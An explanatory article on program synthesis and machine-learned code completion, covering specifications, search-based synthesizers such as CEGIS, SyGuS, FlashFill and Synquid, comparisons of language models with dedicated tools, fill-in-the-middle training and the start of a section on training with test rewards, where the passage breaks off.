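# Program synthesis and code completion with machine learning, and how programming-language techniques make the results reliable

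## What program synthesis and code completion are, and how a program's purpose can be stated

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a statement of what the program should do. Code completion is the narrower task of filling in the next or missing part of a partly written program. The result of either task is right or wrong only relative to a specification, which is any statement of what a program must do, such as a pair of examples, a sentence of English or a logical formula. The two tasks overlap. When a programmer types a function's name and a comment describing it, then asks the editor for the body, the completion amounts to synthesis.

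Compilers and program synthesizers both turn a high-level description into code. In *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama (2018) distinguishes them by whether they search. A compiler applies its transformation rules on a fixed schedule, while a synthesizer has to discover how to do the task. Solar-Lezama acknowledges that the line is blurry because some research compilers also search. Machine learning also looks for a function that fits some data, but usually within a narrow class such as decision trees, whereas synthesis aims at general programs, including ones with loops and recursion.

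### Where the two came from

Program synthesis began as a branch of logic. In the 1950s Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing a circuit from mathematical requirements. In *PROW*, Waldinger and Lee (1969) described a system that took a specification in predicate calculus (the logic of "for all" and "there exists"), found an algorithm by theorem proving and wrote it out in LISP. They claimed that programs made this way contained no logical errors and needed no debugging.

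Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, show how to derive a program from a proof. The user supplies a condition P(a) on the input and a relation R(a, z) between input and output. The system then tries to prove that for every a satisfying P(a), there is a z satisfying R(a, z). The proof must be constructive, meaning that it shows how to find z. Beside each goal, the system records the piece of program built so far. Suppose the goal is "a divides z and b divides z" and the piece of program beside it is z + 1. To apply the fact that every nonzero integer divides 0 to the first half of the goal, the system sets z to 0 in both the goal and the program, which becomes 0 + 1. It still has to show that a is a nonzero integer and that b divides 0. When a goal has been reduced to "true" and the program beside it contains only operations of the target language, that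 program is finished. Manna and Waldinger had not implemented the method, and they left open how a machine should choose among the many possible deductions.

*Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), a survey of the field, notes that deductive methods guarantee that any result they produce is correct, but not that they will finish. A complete formal specification was also often as complicated as the program itself. Some researchers therefore turned to examples, at first to learn small LISP programs. The best-known product of this work is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since the 2013 version, which infers a text transformation from a few cells the user has filled in. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets using Input-Output Examples* (2011) describes the underlying algorithm, which took a fraction of a second on various benchmark examples. In another approach,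 which the Sketch system pioneered, the programmer writes most of the program and leaves holes for the machine to fill.

Code completion began separately, in program editors. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) tested whether the statistical methods that worked for speech recognition would work for code. They counted short sequences of tokens in ten Java projects and measured, in bits per token, how poorly the resulting model predicted code it had not seen. For English text, the figure fell from about 10 bits to just under 8 as the model used more context. For code it was far lower, in some cases under 2 bits. Java's rigid syntax could not explain all of this, since a model trained on one project predicted that project's code better than code from the others. A simple completion engine built on these counts improved on the one in Eclipse, a widely used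 editor.

Neural language models trained on code replaced such counts. OpenAI's Codex showed in 2021 that a model could write well-formed code from an English prompt. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the tools of that period as autocomplete assistants, whose suggestions a developer read one at a time. Current coding agents write, test and debug whole features on their own, and many users accept the result with little or no review. These users need another way to check the code, and every alternative begins with a statement of what the code is for.

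### One task, stated six ways

A user can describe to a machine even a small task, such as sorting a list of integers in ascending order, in at least six forms.

| Form | The sorting task in that form | Who can write it | What can check a program against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output examples | `[3, 1, 2]` gives `[1, 2, 3]` | Anyone who can do the task by hand | A run of the program on the listed inputs |
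| English | "Sort this list of integers" | Anyone | A person's judgement; no mechanical check settles the matter |
| Type signature | `sort : List Int → List Int` | A programmer | A type checker, without running the program |
| Partial program with holes | The skeleton further below | A programmer who knows which algorithm to use | A comparison with the skeleton, for form only |
| Reference program | "Try every rearrangement of the list; return the first that is in order", written as code | A programmer, who can ignore speed | Runs of both programs on the same inputs, or a proof that they always agree |
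| Full contract | Input: a list l of integers. Output: a list z with `ordered(z)` and `perm(l, z)` | Someone at home in formal logic | A test of the condition at run time, or a proof covering all inputs |

People who do not program tend to describe a task by giving examples. Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012), in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, studied spreadsheet help forums and found that most novices explained what they wanted only through one or more examples. The experts who answered often needed several rounds of questions, spread over days, because examples don't specify what should happen on other inputs. The single example in the table fits a program that sorts, one that moves the first element to the end of the list, and one that returns `[1, 2, 3]` whatever the input. FlashFill's language may contain millions of programs that turn "John Smith" into "Smith, J.". The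 spreadsheet tools rank the candidates, preferring simple and general ones, and can point the user to inputs on which the remaining candidates give different outputs. In programming by demonstration, as Solar-Lezama explains, the user also supplies a trace of how the output was produced, which narrows the choice further but takes more work.

An English description covers all inputs at once, but it can be ambiguous. "Sort this list" leaves open whether the largest number comes first or last, and whether the program should alter the original list or return a new one. In an example from Lahiri, a request to remove duplicates from `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` has two equally natural readings. The program could return `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, keeping one copy of each number, or `[1, 3, 4]`, dropping every number that occurs twice. A typical language model writes the first version without asking, whereas a colleague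 would probably ask or know from the project which was wanted.

The type signature specifies only that the function takes and returns a list of integers, so a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Signatures are still useful because programmers write them anyway and a machine can check them quickly. In some research languages, a type can include a logical condition on the value, so a signature can specify as much as a full contract.

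A partial program settles the method and leaves a detail open. In the following skeleton, in a notation close to Python, `??` marks the hole:

```
sort(xs):
    if xs == []: return []
    return insert(xs[0], sort(xs[1:]))

insert(x, ys):
    if ys == [] or ??: return [x] + ys
    return [ys[0]] + insert(x, ys[1:])
```

The first function sorts everything after the first element and then inserts that element where it belongs. The hole can be filled with `x <= ys[0]`, which gives ascending order, or with `x >= ys[0]`, which gives descending order. Both fit the skeleton, so it must be combined with something else, such as a few examples or a contract, to determine which is right. The skeleton makes the search space much smaller.

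A reference program leaves almost nothing about the output undecided. The one in the table is too slow to be practical, since a list of 20 distinct numbers has more than two quintillion rearrangements, but it determines the answer for every input. Gulwani and colleagues observe in their survey that users may find an inefficient program easier to write than a logical relation, and that for some jobs, such as making existing code faster, the program already exists. The drawback is that the new program must also reproduce the reference's bugs and incidental behavior. If the task were to sort customer records by age, the new program would have to put customers of the same age in whatever order the reference happened to put them.

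The contract in the last row comes from Manna and Waldinger, who used sorting as one of their own illustrations. A contract has two parts: a precondition, which says what holds of the input, and a postcondition, which says what must hold of the output. Written out for a list l and a result z, the two halves of the postcondition are:

- ordered(z): for all positions i < j in z, z[i] ≤ z[j].
- perm(l, z): every integer occurs exactly as many times in z as in l.

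The contract needs both conditions. A program that always returns the empty list meets the first, because the empty list is ordered, and a program that returns l unchanged meets the second. The perm condition must also count how many times each number appears. If it required only that l and z contain the same numbers, a program could turn `[2, 1, 1]` into `[1, 2]`. Together the two conditions allow exactly one output for each input, because two ordered lists with the same numbers in the same quantities are the same list. They don't specify the algorithm, its speed or its use of memory. Manna and Waldinger regarded leaving the method open as the point of a specification, which should express a purpose in terms close to human thinking, even terms that no computer could execute directly.

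Lahiri distinguishes three levels of checking a contract, which give different degrees of assurance. Testing evaluates the contract on finitely many inputs. A run-time check evaluates it on every execution in production, which slows the program down and catches a fault only when the fault occurs. A proof covers every input that meets the precondition. A failed check can often supply a counterexample, an input on which the program breaks its contract, and some search methods use counterexamples to guide the search towards a better candidate.

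### The formal structure of code

Programming-language techniques can check code mechanically because code, unlike English, has a precise structure at several levels. A grammar is a set of rules that define which strings of symbols are well-formed programs. For example, one rule might allow two expressions with `<=` between them to form an expression, but no rule allows `x <= )`. A parser works out how the rules produce a program and represents the result as a syntax tree. The tree for `x <= ys[0]` has the comparison at its root and two branches, one for `x` and one for the lookup of position 0 in `ys`. Most tools work on this tree rather than the raw text.

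A type system is a set of rules about which kinds of value may be used where, checked without running the program. The expression `x <= ys` obeys the grammar, but it compares an integer with a list, so a type checker will reject it if the language forbids such comparisons. Static analysis is the broader practice of examining code for errors or other properties without running it. An analyser might check whether `ys[0]` can run when `ys` is empty, which would crash the program.

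The answer depends on semantics, the rules that determine what a program does when it runs. In the skeleton, the test `ys == []` is to the left of `or`. Python evaluates the left side first and skips the right side if the left is true, so the lookup never runs on an empty list. In a language that always evaluated both sides, the same code would crash on its first insertion. Any proof about a program is a proof about its semantics, which someone must define mathematically before a machine can check the proof.

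### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is sound for a property if every program it accepts has the property, and complete if it accepts every program that has the property. An unsound checker therefore accepts some programs that lack the property, and an incomplete one rejects some that have it. Soundness or completeness alone is trivial to achieve, because a checker that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete.

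Useful checkers usually give up some soundness to keep completeness, or the reverse. A typical type checker rejects a program that adds a number to a piece of text, even if that line is in a branch that can never run. It does not work out which branches run, so it stays sound by rejecting some harmless programs. Tests are complete if their expected outputs are right, because every correct sorting program passes them. They are unsound because an incorrect program can pass too. For example, a program that just moves the first element to the end passes the test on `[3, 1, 2]`.

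Better engineering cannot fully remove the trade-off. Rice's theorem, from computability theory, implies that for any non-trivial property of what programs in a general-purpose language compute, no checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish. Any checker must therefore sometimes reject a good program, accept a bad one, or run out of time.

Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. If we view a specification as a test of programs, this is the reverse of how the words are used for checkers.

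### How a language model produces code

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. Hindle and colleagues define such a model as a probability distribution over whole sequences of tokens, which breaks down into a product with one factor for each token given those before it:

p(a₁ a₂ … aₙ) = p(a₁) · p(a₂ | a₁) · p(a₃ | a₁ a₂) · … · p(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Their own model estimated each factor by counting, using only the few preceding tokens. To estimate the probability of a fourth token after a given three, it divided the number of times all four appeared in sequence in the training code by the number of times the first three appeared followed by any token. A modern model replaces the counts with a neural network whose input is the whole prompt and everything generated so far, often many thousands of tokens. The network assigns a probability to every token in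 its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

No step in this loop checks the code against a specification. The probabilities reflect which tokens tend to follow which in the training material, and later training that may have rewarded working code. At the hole in the sorting skeleton, `x <= ys[0]` and `x >= ys[0]` are both ordinary code, and a model may give each some probability. The distribution also covers token sequences that are not programs at all. Once a token is chosen, it stays in the text. A model can write out a reconsideration or a check of its work, which often helps, but it chooses those tokens in the same way. An agent that runs its code and reads the error message gets new information from the run.

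*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong on problems with exact answers. The model GPT-5, since superseded, got one attempt at each of 433 specifications for small controllers, written in a logic of events over time. When it had to answer in a terse circuit format, it produced 343 answers, of which 150 were correct, 145 broke the rules of the format and 48 were well-formed but violated the specification. When it answered the same problems in a more readable modelling language, it produced 361 answers, of which 229 were correct, 51 had syntax errors, 40 had the wrong meaning and 41 were left undecided because the checker ran out of time. The change of notation alone thus made a considerable difference to the success rate. Chance also affected the results. Qwen-2.5-Coder, an older open model, sometimes solved a problem on the first try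 and sometimes needed as many as 135 tries with an identical prompt. Newer models would presumably score higher, but users still could not tell from the score which answers to trust. In the experiment, the checker provided that information.

### The questions to ask of a generated program

For a program from any source, the checks fall into a natural order, and a program can pass each one and fail the next.

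1. Does the program parse? A missing bracket is enough to stop it here.
2. Does it type-check? A comparison of an integer with a list parses and fails.
3. Does it pass tests? A function that returns its input unchanged has the right type, and one run on `[3, 1, 2]` exposes it.
4. Is there a proof that it meets its specification? The program that moves the first element to the end survives that test, but no proof of the sorting contract can succeed, because it turns `[2, 1, 3]` into `[1, 3, 2]`.
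5. Does the specification say what its author meant? If the user wanted the largest number first, a flawless proof of the ascending contract certifies the wrong program.

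## Searching a space of programs for one that meets a formal specification

A search-based synthesizer, unlike a language model writing freely, builds every candidate program from a grammar's rules and returns one only after a checker accepts it. The difficulty is that it may have to examine many candidates.

Take max(x, y), which returns the larger of two integers, and a small language with this grammar:

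```
E ::= x | y | 0 | 1 | E + E | if C then E else E
C ::= E <= E
```

An expression E is one of four symbols, a sum, or a conditional whose condition C compares two expressions. The simplest method, enumeration, goes through the expressions in order of size and checks each one. If size means the number of nodes in the syntax tree, `x` has size 1 and `x + y` has size 3. The correct program, `if x <= y then y else x`, has size 6, with one node for the conditional, three for the comparison and two for the branches.

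| Size | Expressions of exactly that size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 5 | 128 |
| 6 | 256 |
| 8 | 6,144 |
| 10 | 114,688 |
| 12 | 1,966,080 |

Only 404 expressions have size 6 or less, so a computer finds max almost immediately. Beyond that size, every two extra nodes multiply the count by at least 17, even though this language has only two operators besides the comparison. Practical synthesizers therefore try to avoid building most candidates.

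Types rule out some candidate programs. The grammar above keeps integers and conditions separate, so it never produces `(x <= y) + 1`. If any expression could appear anywhere, there would be 3,172 candidates up to size 6 instead of 404.

Many of the remaining expressions compute the same thing. To prune them by observational equivalence, the enumerator runs each expression on a few test inputs and keeps one from each group with identical outputs. On the inputs (0,1), (1,0), (0,0) and (1,1), `x + 0` matches `x`, and `y + x` matches `x + y`. Only six of the 16 sums of size 3 give new results. The saving grows with size because the enumerator builds larger expressions only from those it kept. It builds 48 sums of size 5 instead of 128, and keeps 10.

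This pruning depends on the test inputs. The conditions `x <= 1` and `x <= x` are both true on all four inputs, so the enumerator keeps only one of them, although they differ when x is 2. Whenever a new test input is added, the enumerator has to reconsider the expressions it discarded.

### Learning from counterexamples

No finite set of tests can cover every pair of integers. The synthesizer has to find an expression e such that, for all inputs x, the specification φ holds of x and the output of e on x:

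∃e. ∀x. φ(x, e(x))

The order of "there is" and "for all" matters. The University of Washington course notes *Theory* give the example of asking a solver for a constant c such that c · x = x + x. If the solver may choose both c and x, it can return c = 0 and x = 0, which satisfies the equation but is useless. If the equation must hold for every x, the solver has to return c = 2.

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) splits the problem between a component that proposes candidates and a verifier that tries to refute them:

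1. Start with an empty set of test inputs.
2. Find a candidate that meets the specification on every input in the set. If there is none, stop, because no program in the space meets the specification.
3. Ask the verifier for any input on which the candidate breaks the specification. If no such input exists, return the candidate.
4. Otherwise, add that input to the set and go back to step 2.

The verifier is often an SMT solver, a program that can decide whether many kinds of logical formulas over data such as numbers and arrays have a solution. The specification of max requires the result to be at least x, at least y, and equal to x or y. To check the candidate `x + y`, the solver searches for integers that violate one of these requirements. It could find x = 1, y = 1, where the result is 2, which equals neither x nor y. If the solver proves that no such integers exist for a candidate, that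 candidate is correct for all of the infinitely many inputs.

A full run for max could go as follows.

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) | Candidate's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x` | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | `y` | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | `1` | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | `x + y` | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | `if x <= 0 then y else x` | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | `if 1 <= y then y else x` | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
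| 7 | `if x <= y then y else x` | none | | |

Each candidate gives the right answer on all earlier counterexamples. After round 4, no expression smaller than size 6 does so, but twelve conditionals of size 6 do. Only the one in round 7 and its mirror image, `if y <= x then x else y`, are correct. The other ten pass because the counterexamples so far contain only zeros and ones. The input (1, 2) eliminates seven of them, and (2, 1) eliminates the other three.

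The number of rounds the loop needs depends on the order of the candidates. In *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, Alur, Bodik and colleagues describe a run that uses a slightly richer grammar but matches the first four rounds in the table. Their enumerator then happened to reach the correct conditional first. It had enumerated about 200 expressions and stored about 80, but sent only five to the solver, which saves time because a solver call can take far longer than running a test.

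Jha and Seshia (2014) proved in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that having the verifier always return the smallest counterexample does not enlarge the set of problems that CEGIS can solve.

The guarantee on the result can be no stronger than what the verifier can prove. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) points out that some versions of CEGIS use a verifier that can find counterexamples but cannot prove that there are none. A program that passes such a verifier has passed a demanding test but has not been proved to meet the specification.

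CEGIS may also fail to stop. Alur and colleagues give the specification f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x, with a grammar that allows only variables, constants and sums. No expression in this grammar satisfies the specification for all integers, but a large enough constant satisfies it on any finite set of counterexamples, so the loop can propose larger constants forever. If the grammar also allows conditionals, max(x, y) is a solution.

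### Sketches and a common problem format

CEGIS began with sketches, the partial programs with holes described earlier, and used a reference program as the specification. One sketch in lecture slides by Aldrich, Le Goues and Padhye counts how many bits of a 16-bit word are 1:

```
loop (??) {
    x = (x & ??) + ((x >> ??) & ??);
}
```

The programmer supplies the idea of repeatedly adding one part of the word to a shifted copy of another, using masks to select the bits. The synthesizer finds the number of repetitions and the constants for each. The completed version has four repetitions, with shifts of 1, 2, 8 and 4 and a different mask each time. A person can easily get one of these constants wrong, but the synthesizer checks the result against a simple bit-counting program.

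With a well-chosen sketch, CEGIS can find a correct program after only a few counterexamples. The University of Washington notes include a sketch of the sign function, which returns −1, 0 or 1, with five holes that can each hold one of those values. Of the 3⁵ = 243 ways of filling them, CEGIS found a correct one in three rounds, after the counterexamples 5 and −3, and took about a second. In the worst case, though, the time grows exponentially.

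Sketching tools and other synthesizers at first used incompatible inputs, which made them hard to compare. Alur and colleagues therefore defined syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS) in 2013. A SyGuS problem consists of a background theory such as integer arithmetic, the type of the unknown function, a logical formula about it and a grammar of allowed answers. The solver must find an expression from the grammar that makes the formula true for all inputs. In the first version of the format, the max problem reads:

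```
(set-logic LIA)
(synth-fun max ((x Int) (y Int)) Int
  ((Start Int (x y 0 1 (+ Start Start)
                       (ite Cond Start Start)))
   (Cond Bool ((<= Start Start)))))
(declare-var x Int)
(declare-var y Int)
(constraint (>= (max x y) x))
(constraint (>= (max x y) y))
(constraint (or (= (max x y) x) (= (max x y) y)))
(check-synth)
```

`LIA` stands for linear integer arithmetic and `ite` for if-then-else. The grammar can also express requirements that the formula cannot. For example, a user who wants a fast way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices can write a grammar that allows only seven multiplications.

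The common format let Alur and colleagues compare three ways of finding candidate programs. One enumerated expressions by size, another used an SMT solver to search for a fitting syntax tree, and the third made random changes to an expression and tended to keep changes that helped it pass more tests. Plain enumeration beat the random search on all but two problems. The SMT-based search failed on 29 of 57 bit-manipulation problems, although the more carefully tuned Sketch system failed on only 11. These were early prototypes, but the results explain why enumeration with good pruning remained popular.

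### Keeping every program that fits the examples

FlashFill, the Excel feature introduced earlier, builds a compact representation of all the programs that fit the user's examples, then chooses among them.

Suppose a user wants to turn "(425)-706-7709" into "425-706-7709". The output has 12 characters, and there are 2,048 ways to cut it into consecutive pieces. A program might copy "425" from the input, print a hyphen, copy "706" and so on, or it might copy "425" and then "-706-7709". *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets using Input-Output Examples* describes an algorithm that draws a graph with a node for each of the 13 positions before, between and after the characters. An edge from one position to a later one represents the piece of output between them, so the graph has only 78 edges. Each edge holds all the ways of producing its piece, such as printing it as a constant or copying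 it from the input. Any path from the first node to the last, with one of these ways chosen for each edge, is a program that fits the example.

The copying steps use the same trick. To copy "706", a program needs one rule for where the piece starts and another for where it ends, such as "after the first hyphen" and "before the last hyphen". If there are 20 possible rules for the start and 20 for the end, the algorithm stores those 40 rules instead of all 400 pairs.

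For a second example, the algorithm builds another graph and intersects the two, which leaves only the programs that fit both examples. If none are left, perhaps because some phone numbers lack an area code, the algorithm sorts the examples into groups whose examples can share a program and looks for a condition on the input that distinguishes the groups. On more than 100 problems, with up to 10 examples each, it took less than 0.1 seconds on average, and no problem needed more than four rounds of interaction with the user.

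Every program the search returns reproduces the examples, but it may do so by coincidence. One user wanted to keep the page-hit counts of links in a "pictures" directory and set the rest to zero. The synthesized program did this correctly, but it checked for six slashes in the link instead of the word "pictures". In that spreadsheet, only the picture links had six slashes. The program would have wrongly kept the count for any other page stored equally deep.

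### Synthesis from refinement types

Refinement types are the types with logical conditions mentioned earlier. Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama (2015), in *Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types*, presented Synquid, a tool that uses such types to reject parts of a program before the rest exists. One of their examples is `replicate`, which makes a list of n copies of a value x:

```
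replicate : n:Nat → x:α → {List α | len ν = n}
```

`Nat` is the type of integers from zero up, α stands for any type, and ν is the result. The signature requires only that the list has length n, but because the function must work for every α, x is the only value it can put in the list.

Synquid first tries the empty list, which has length 0, and its solver finds the weakest condition under which this meets the requirement, n ≤ 0. That condition becomes the test of an if-then-else. For the other branch, where n is positive, Synquid eventually tries a recursive call. To guarantee that the recursion ends, the first argument of the call must be smaller than n and not negative. Synquid can therefore reject n and n + 1 without building the rest of the branch, and it chooses n − 1. The finished branch puts x in front of `replicate (n - 1) x`. Synquid finds the complete program in a fraction of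 a second.

Early rejection helps more on harder problems. Synquid took under two seconds to synthesize a function that inserts a value into a binary search tree, which keeps smaller values to the left and larger ones to the right. When Polikarpova and colleagues switched off one form of early rejection, the same problem took over two minutes. Synquid also synthesized five sorting algorithms.

For most of these, the user had to do the creative part of the job by supplying the signature of a helper function, such as one that merges two sorted lists. In one case, Synquid was given only `foldr`, a general function that processes a list one element at a time. It inferred that it needed a helper function to insert an element into a sorted list, and then wrote one.

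The proof that comes with such a program covers only what the type states. Synquid's signature for sorting compares only the sets of elements in the input and output, so a program that drops repeated numbers still satisfies it.

### Using machine learning to choose what to try first

All of these methods must choose which candidates to try first. A learned model can guide this choice with little risk, because the checker still examines every candidate. A bad guess can slow the search or make it miss a solution, but it cannot make the search accept a program that the checker would reject.

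DeepCoder, which Balog and colleagues published in 2017, trained a neural network to estimate from input-output examples which functions of a small list-processing language the solution would use. If all the outputs are in order, for example, the solution probably sorts something. The search then tried programs with the likely functions first.

DreamCoder, by Ellis and colleagues (2021), also changed the language. After solving a batch of problems, it added pieces of code that recurred in the solutions to its library as new functions. The max example shows why this helps. Finding the largest of three numbers takes an expression of size 16 in the small grammar with a third variable z. Once max is in the library, `max(max(x, y), z)` has size 5, and only 1,055 expressions are that small.

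Language models let a synthesizer guide its search without first having solved similar problems. HySynth (2024) sampled about 100 programs per task from a language model, counted how often they used each grammar rule, and searched the more frequent rules first. Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026), in *Narcissus*, identify two weaknesses in this approach. It ignores where in the program the model used a rule, and it gives a rule that the model never used such low priority that the search hardly ever reaches it.

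Narcissus stores the programs proposed by a language model as syntax trees. To fill a hole in a partial program, it looks at the path from the root of the tree to the hole and counts the proposals that share this path. If c proposals share it and s of these continue with rule r, the rule gets a score of s/c. Narcissus adds a score for fragments that recur anywhere in the proposals, a preference for programs of about the same size as the proposals, and a constant that keeps every rule available to the search. The search does not call the language model.

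The constant matters most when the model is nearly always wrong. The model's proposals themselves solved about 1% of 587 bit-manipulation tasks. Unguided enumeration solved 302 and Narcissus solved 350, but search with weights based on rule counts solved only 102 or 57, depending on the search method.

The test used 100 visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark and a fixed language with 320 grammar rules. Unguided search solved 4 puzzles, the proposals that obeyed the grammar solved 13, and Narcissus solved 40. Most of the proposals came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, so these figures don't indicate what the best models could do. The specifications were only input-output examples, so a puzzle counted as solved when a program fitted its examples.

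Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *ReaComp*, used language models to write the search program instead. They gave coding agents about 100 records of a model's successful and failed attempts at a type of problem, and the agents turned these into ordinary Python programs that solve new problems without a model. One test used 1,216 tasks that each require a sequence of up to 20 text replacements.

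| Method | Tasks solved | Model tokens (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent working on each task separately | 24.9% | 1,046.8 | about $224 |
| Up to 32 attempts by the model gpt-oss-120b | 68.4% | 332.1 | $57.83 |
| Seven agent-written solvers together | 84.7% | 0 | $7.11, to write them |
| The solvers first, then the model on what is left | 85.8% | 71.6 | $19.89 |

On an easier set, with at most five replacements, the model solved 93.8% of tasks over repeated attempts and the seven solvers solved 91.3%. The solvers did better only on the harder set, where sequences could be long. Naik and colleagues observed that on hard tasks the model kept returning to the same ideas within an attempt and explored them again in later ones.

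### Language models against dedicated synthesis tools

Egolf and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in March 2026. They used the controller problems described earlier, SyGuS problems, distributed protocols with missing expressions, and sketches of recursive functions on lists and trees. For each kind of problem, they chose a leading dedicated tool. Each method had 10 minutes per problem, or 15 for the recursive functions. The open model Qwen-2.5-Coder could answer the same prompt repeatedly until a checker accepted its answer or time ran out, but it received no feedback on its mistakes. GPT-5 had one attempt and a limit of 16,384 output tokens.

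| Problems | Number | Dedicated tool | Qwen-2.5-Coder | GPT-5 | Mean time per solved problem, tool / GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 50 | 229 | 4.6 s / 107 s |
| SyGuS | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 96 | 143 | 1.8 s / 29 s |
| Distributed protocols | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 102 | 136 | 71 s / 102 s |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 39 | 41 | 39 s / 48 s |

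The controller row gives the models' results in the notation in which they scored higher. Because ltlsynt's method guarantees correctness, the row also counts 42 of its results that the separate checker could not confirm in time. Without them, ltlsynt's total is 354, which is still more than the 342 GPT-5 would have reached if it had been right on its 41 undecided answers and on the 72 problems where it ran out of tokens.

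GPT-5 did better than the dedicated tools on SyGuS problems. Li, Parsert and Polgreen (2024) had earlier found that GPT-3.5 did worse than cvc5, while a hybrid of model and enumeration beat both. The two studies used different problems, but models had clearly improved a great deal in between. Current models have probably widened the gap on SyGuS and may have narrowed the one on controllers. The speed comparison is less likely to have changed much, especially as the dedicated tools ran on ordinary processors.

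The two approaches also failed on different problems. Of the 148 SyGuS problems, 147 were solved by at least one method, and GPT-5 and Qwen together solved 17 protocol problems that PolySemist could not. Egolf and colleagues therefore suggest running both kinds of tool side by side. Repeated sampling can return the same candidate many times, whereas an enumerator can be designed never to repeat one. On one recursive function, Qwen gave 516 answers, only two of which were distinct.

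### When to use symbolic search

Symbolic search is still the better choice for small programs with an exact specification, particularly in a notation that language models have rarely seen. It also suits settings such as spreadsheets, where the same kind of task comes up thousands of times and each answer has to be quick and use little computation. If the space is finite, symbolic search can also show that no program in the space meets the specification, whereas a language model's failure to find a program doesn't show that none exists. Egolf and colleagues left unsolvable controller problems out of their test to avoid confusing the models.

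The main limit of this kind of search is size. One of the 2013 SyGuS problems was to write a loop-free function that finds the position of an element in a sorted list of fixed length. None of the three prototypes solved it for lists longer than 4 elements, and Sketch got no further than 7. The obstacle in these problems was the number of possible functions, not the work of checking each one.

Pruning, types and learned guidance let enumerative search find larger programs, but the user still has to provide a grammar and a specification, and often the signatures of helper functions. Few everyday programming projects have any of these. A developer who wants a web application of several thousand lines, built on libraries without formal specifications, has little use for enumeration and will usually turn to a language model.

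## Generating code with a language model: completion, sampling and evolutionary search

A language model learns syntax, libraries and common algorithms from existing code, so its user does not need to supply a grammar or helper signatures. The form of its training determines which kinds of completion it can do.

### Next-token training

The basic training task is to predict the next token in an existing file. At each position, the training software computes a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. The software adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

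*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex in this way. The team gathered 159 GB of Python from 54 million public repositories and trained the model on 100 billion tokens. To test it, they wrote HumanEval, 164 small problems that each have a function signature, an English description and tests (7.7 on average). GPT-3, a general language model, solved none of them. Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem, and a version trained further on correct standalone functions solved 37.7%. Current models are far better, but the penalty still measures only how well a model predicts its training files, bugs included, so the quality of its code depends heavily on which files are chosen.

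### Filling in the middle

A model trained from left to right can use only the text before the cursor, but programmers often edit in the middle of a file. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, solved this by cutting training files at two random points and moving the middle piece of each to the end. The table shows this rearrangement applied to the insertion function from the sorting skeleton, in a file that ends with a test.

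| Order in training | Piece | Text | Order in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefix | `insert(x, ys): if ys == [] or` | 1 |
| 2 | Suffix | `: return [x] + ys`, the last line of the function, and a test that `sort([2, 1])` gives `[1, 2]` | 3 |
| 3 | Middle | `x <= ys[0]` | 2 |

A special marker token precedes each piece, and another marks the end of the text. The model still predicts the next token, but it already has the suffix in its context when it reaches the middle. In this example, the test at the end of the file is the only evidence that the order should be ascending.

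The editor sends the prefix and the suffix, followed by the marker that opens the middle. The model then generates code until it produces the end marker, which signals that the new code joins the suffix. If no end marker appears within a reasonable length, the completion is often poor.

Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without this rearrangement. Rearranging half of the files did not make the models worse at ordinary left-to-right prediction. Adding the skill to an already trained model took a lot of extra computation to reach a similar level.

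### Context from the rest of the repository

Code in a project depends on definitions in other files. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts customers by age. The open file may not show whether the project stores an age or a date of birth, and a model without that information may use a field that does not exist. Completion tools therefore search the repository for relevant code and add it to the prompt.

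Simple retrieval tools fetch the files that the open file imports, or the snippets that share the most words with the code around the cursor. Others use a neural network to turn each snippet into a list of numbers, so that snippets with similar meaning get similar numbers, and then fetch the closest matches. Retrieval changes the model's input but not its weights, so it works for private code and for code written after the model's training.

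Too much context can make a model perform worse. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for training coding agents, describes an agent that judged generated repositories. The agent tended to read large parts of the code when it needed only the entry points and signatures. The extra code used up space in the prompt and diluted the agent's attention to the relevant parts.

### Training on test results

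Next-token training rewards a model for predicting existing code, whether or not that code works, whereas reinforcement learning can reward it for writing code that passes tests. In one common form, the model writes several programs for the same task, and the training software runs the tests on each. A program that passes them all gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. The software then subtracts the group's average from each reward. If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, so the two successes score +0.75 and the six failures −0.25. The software raises the probability of the tokens in the successful programs and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones, in proportion to these scores.

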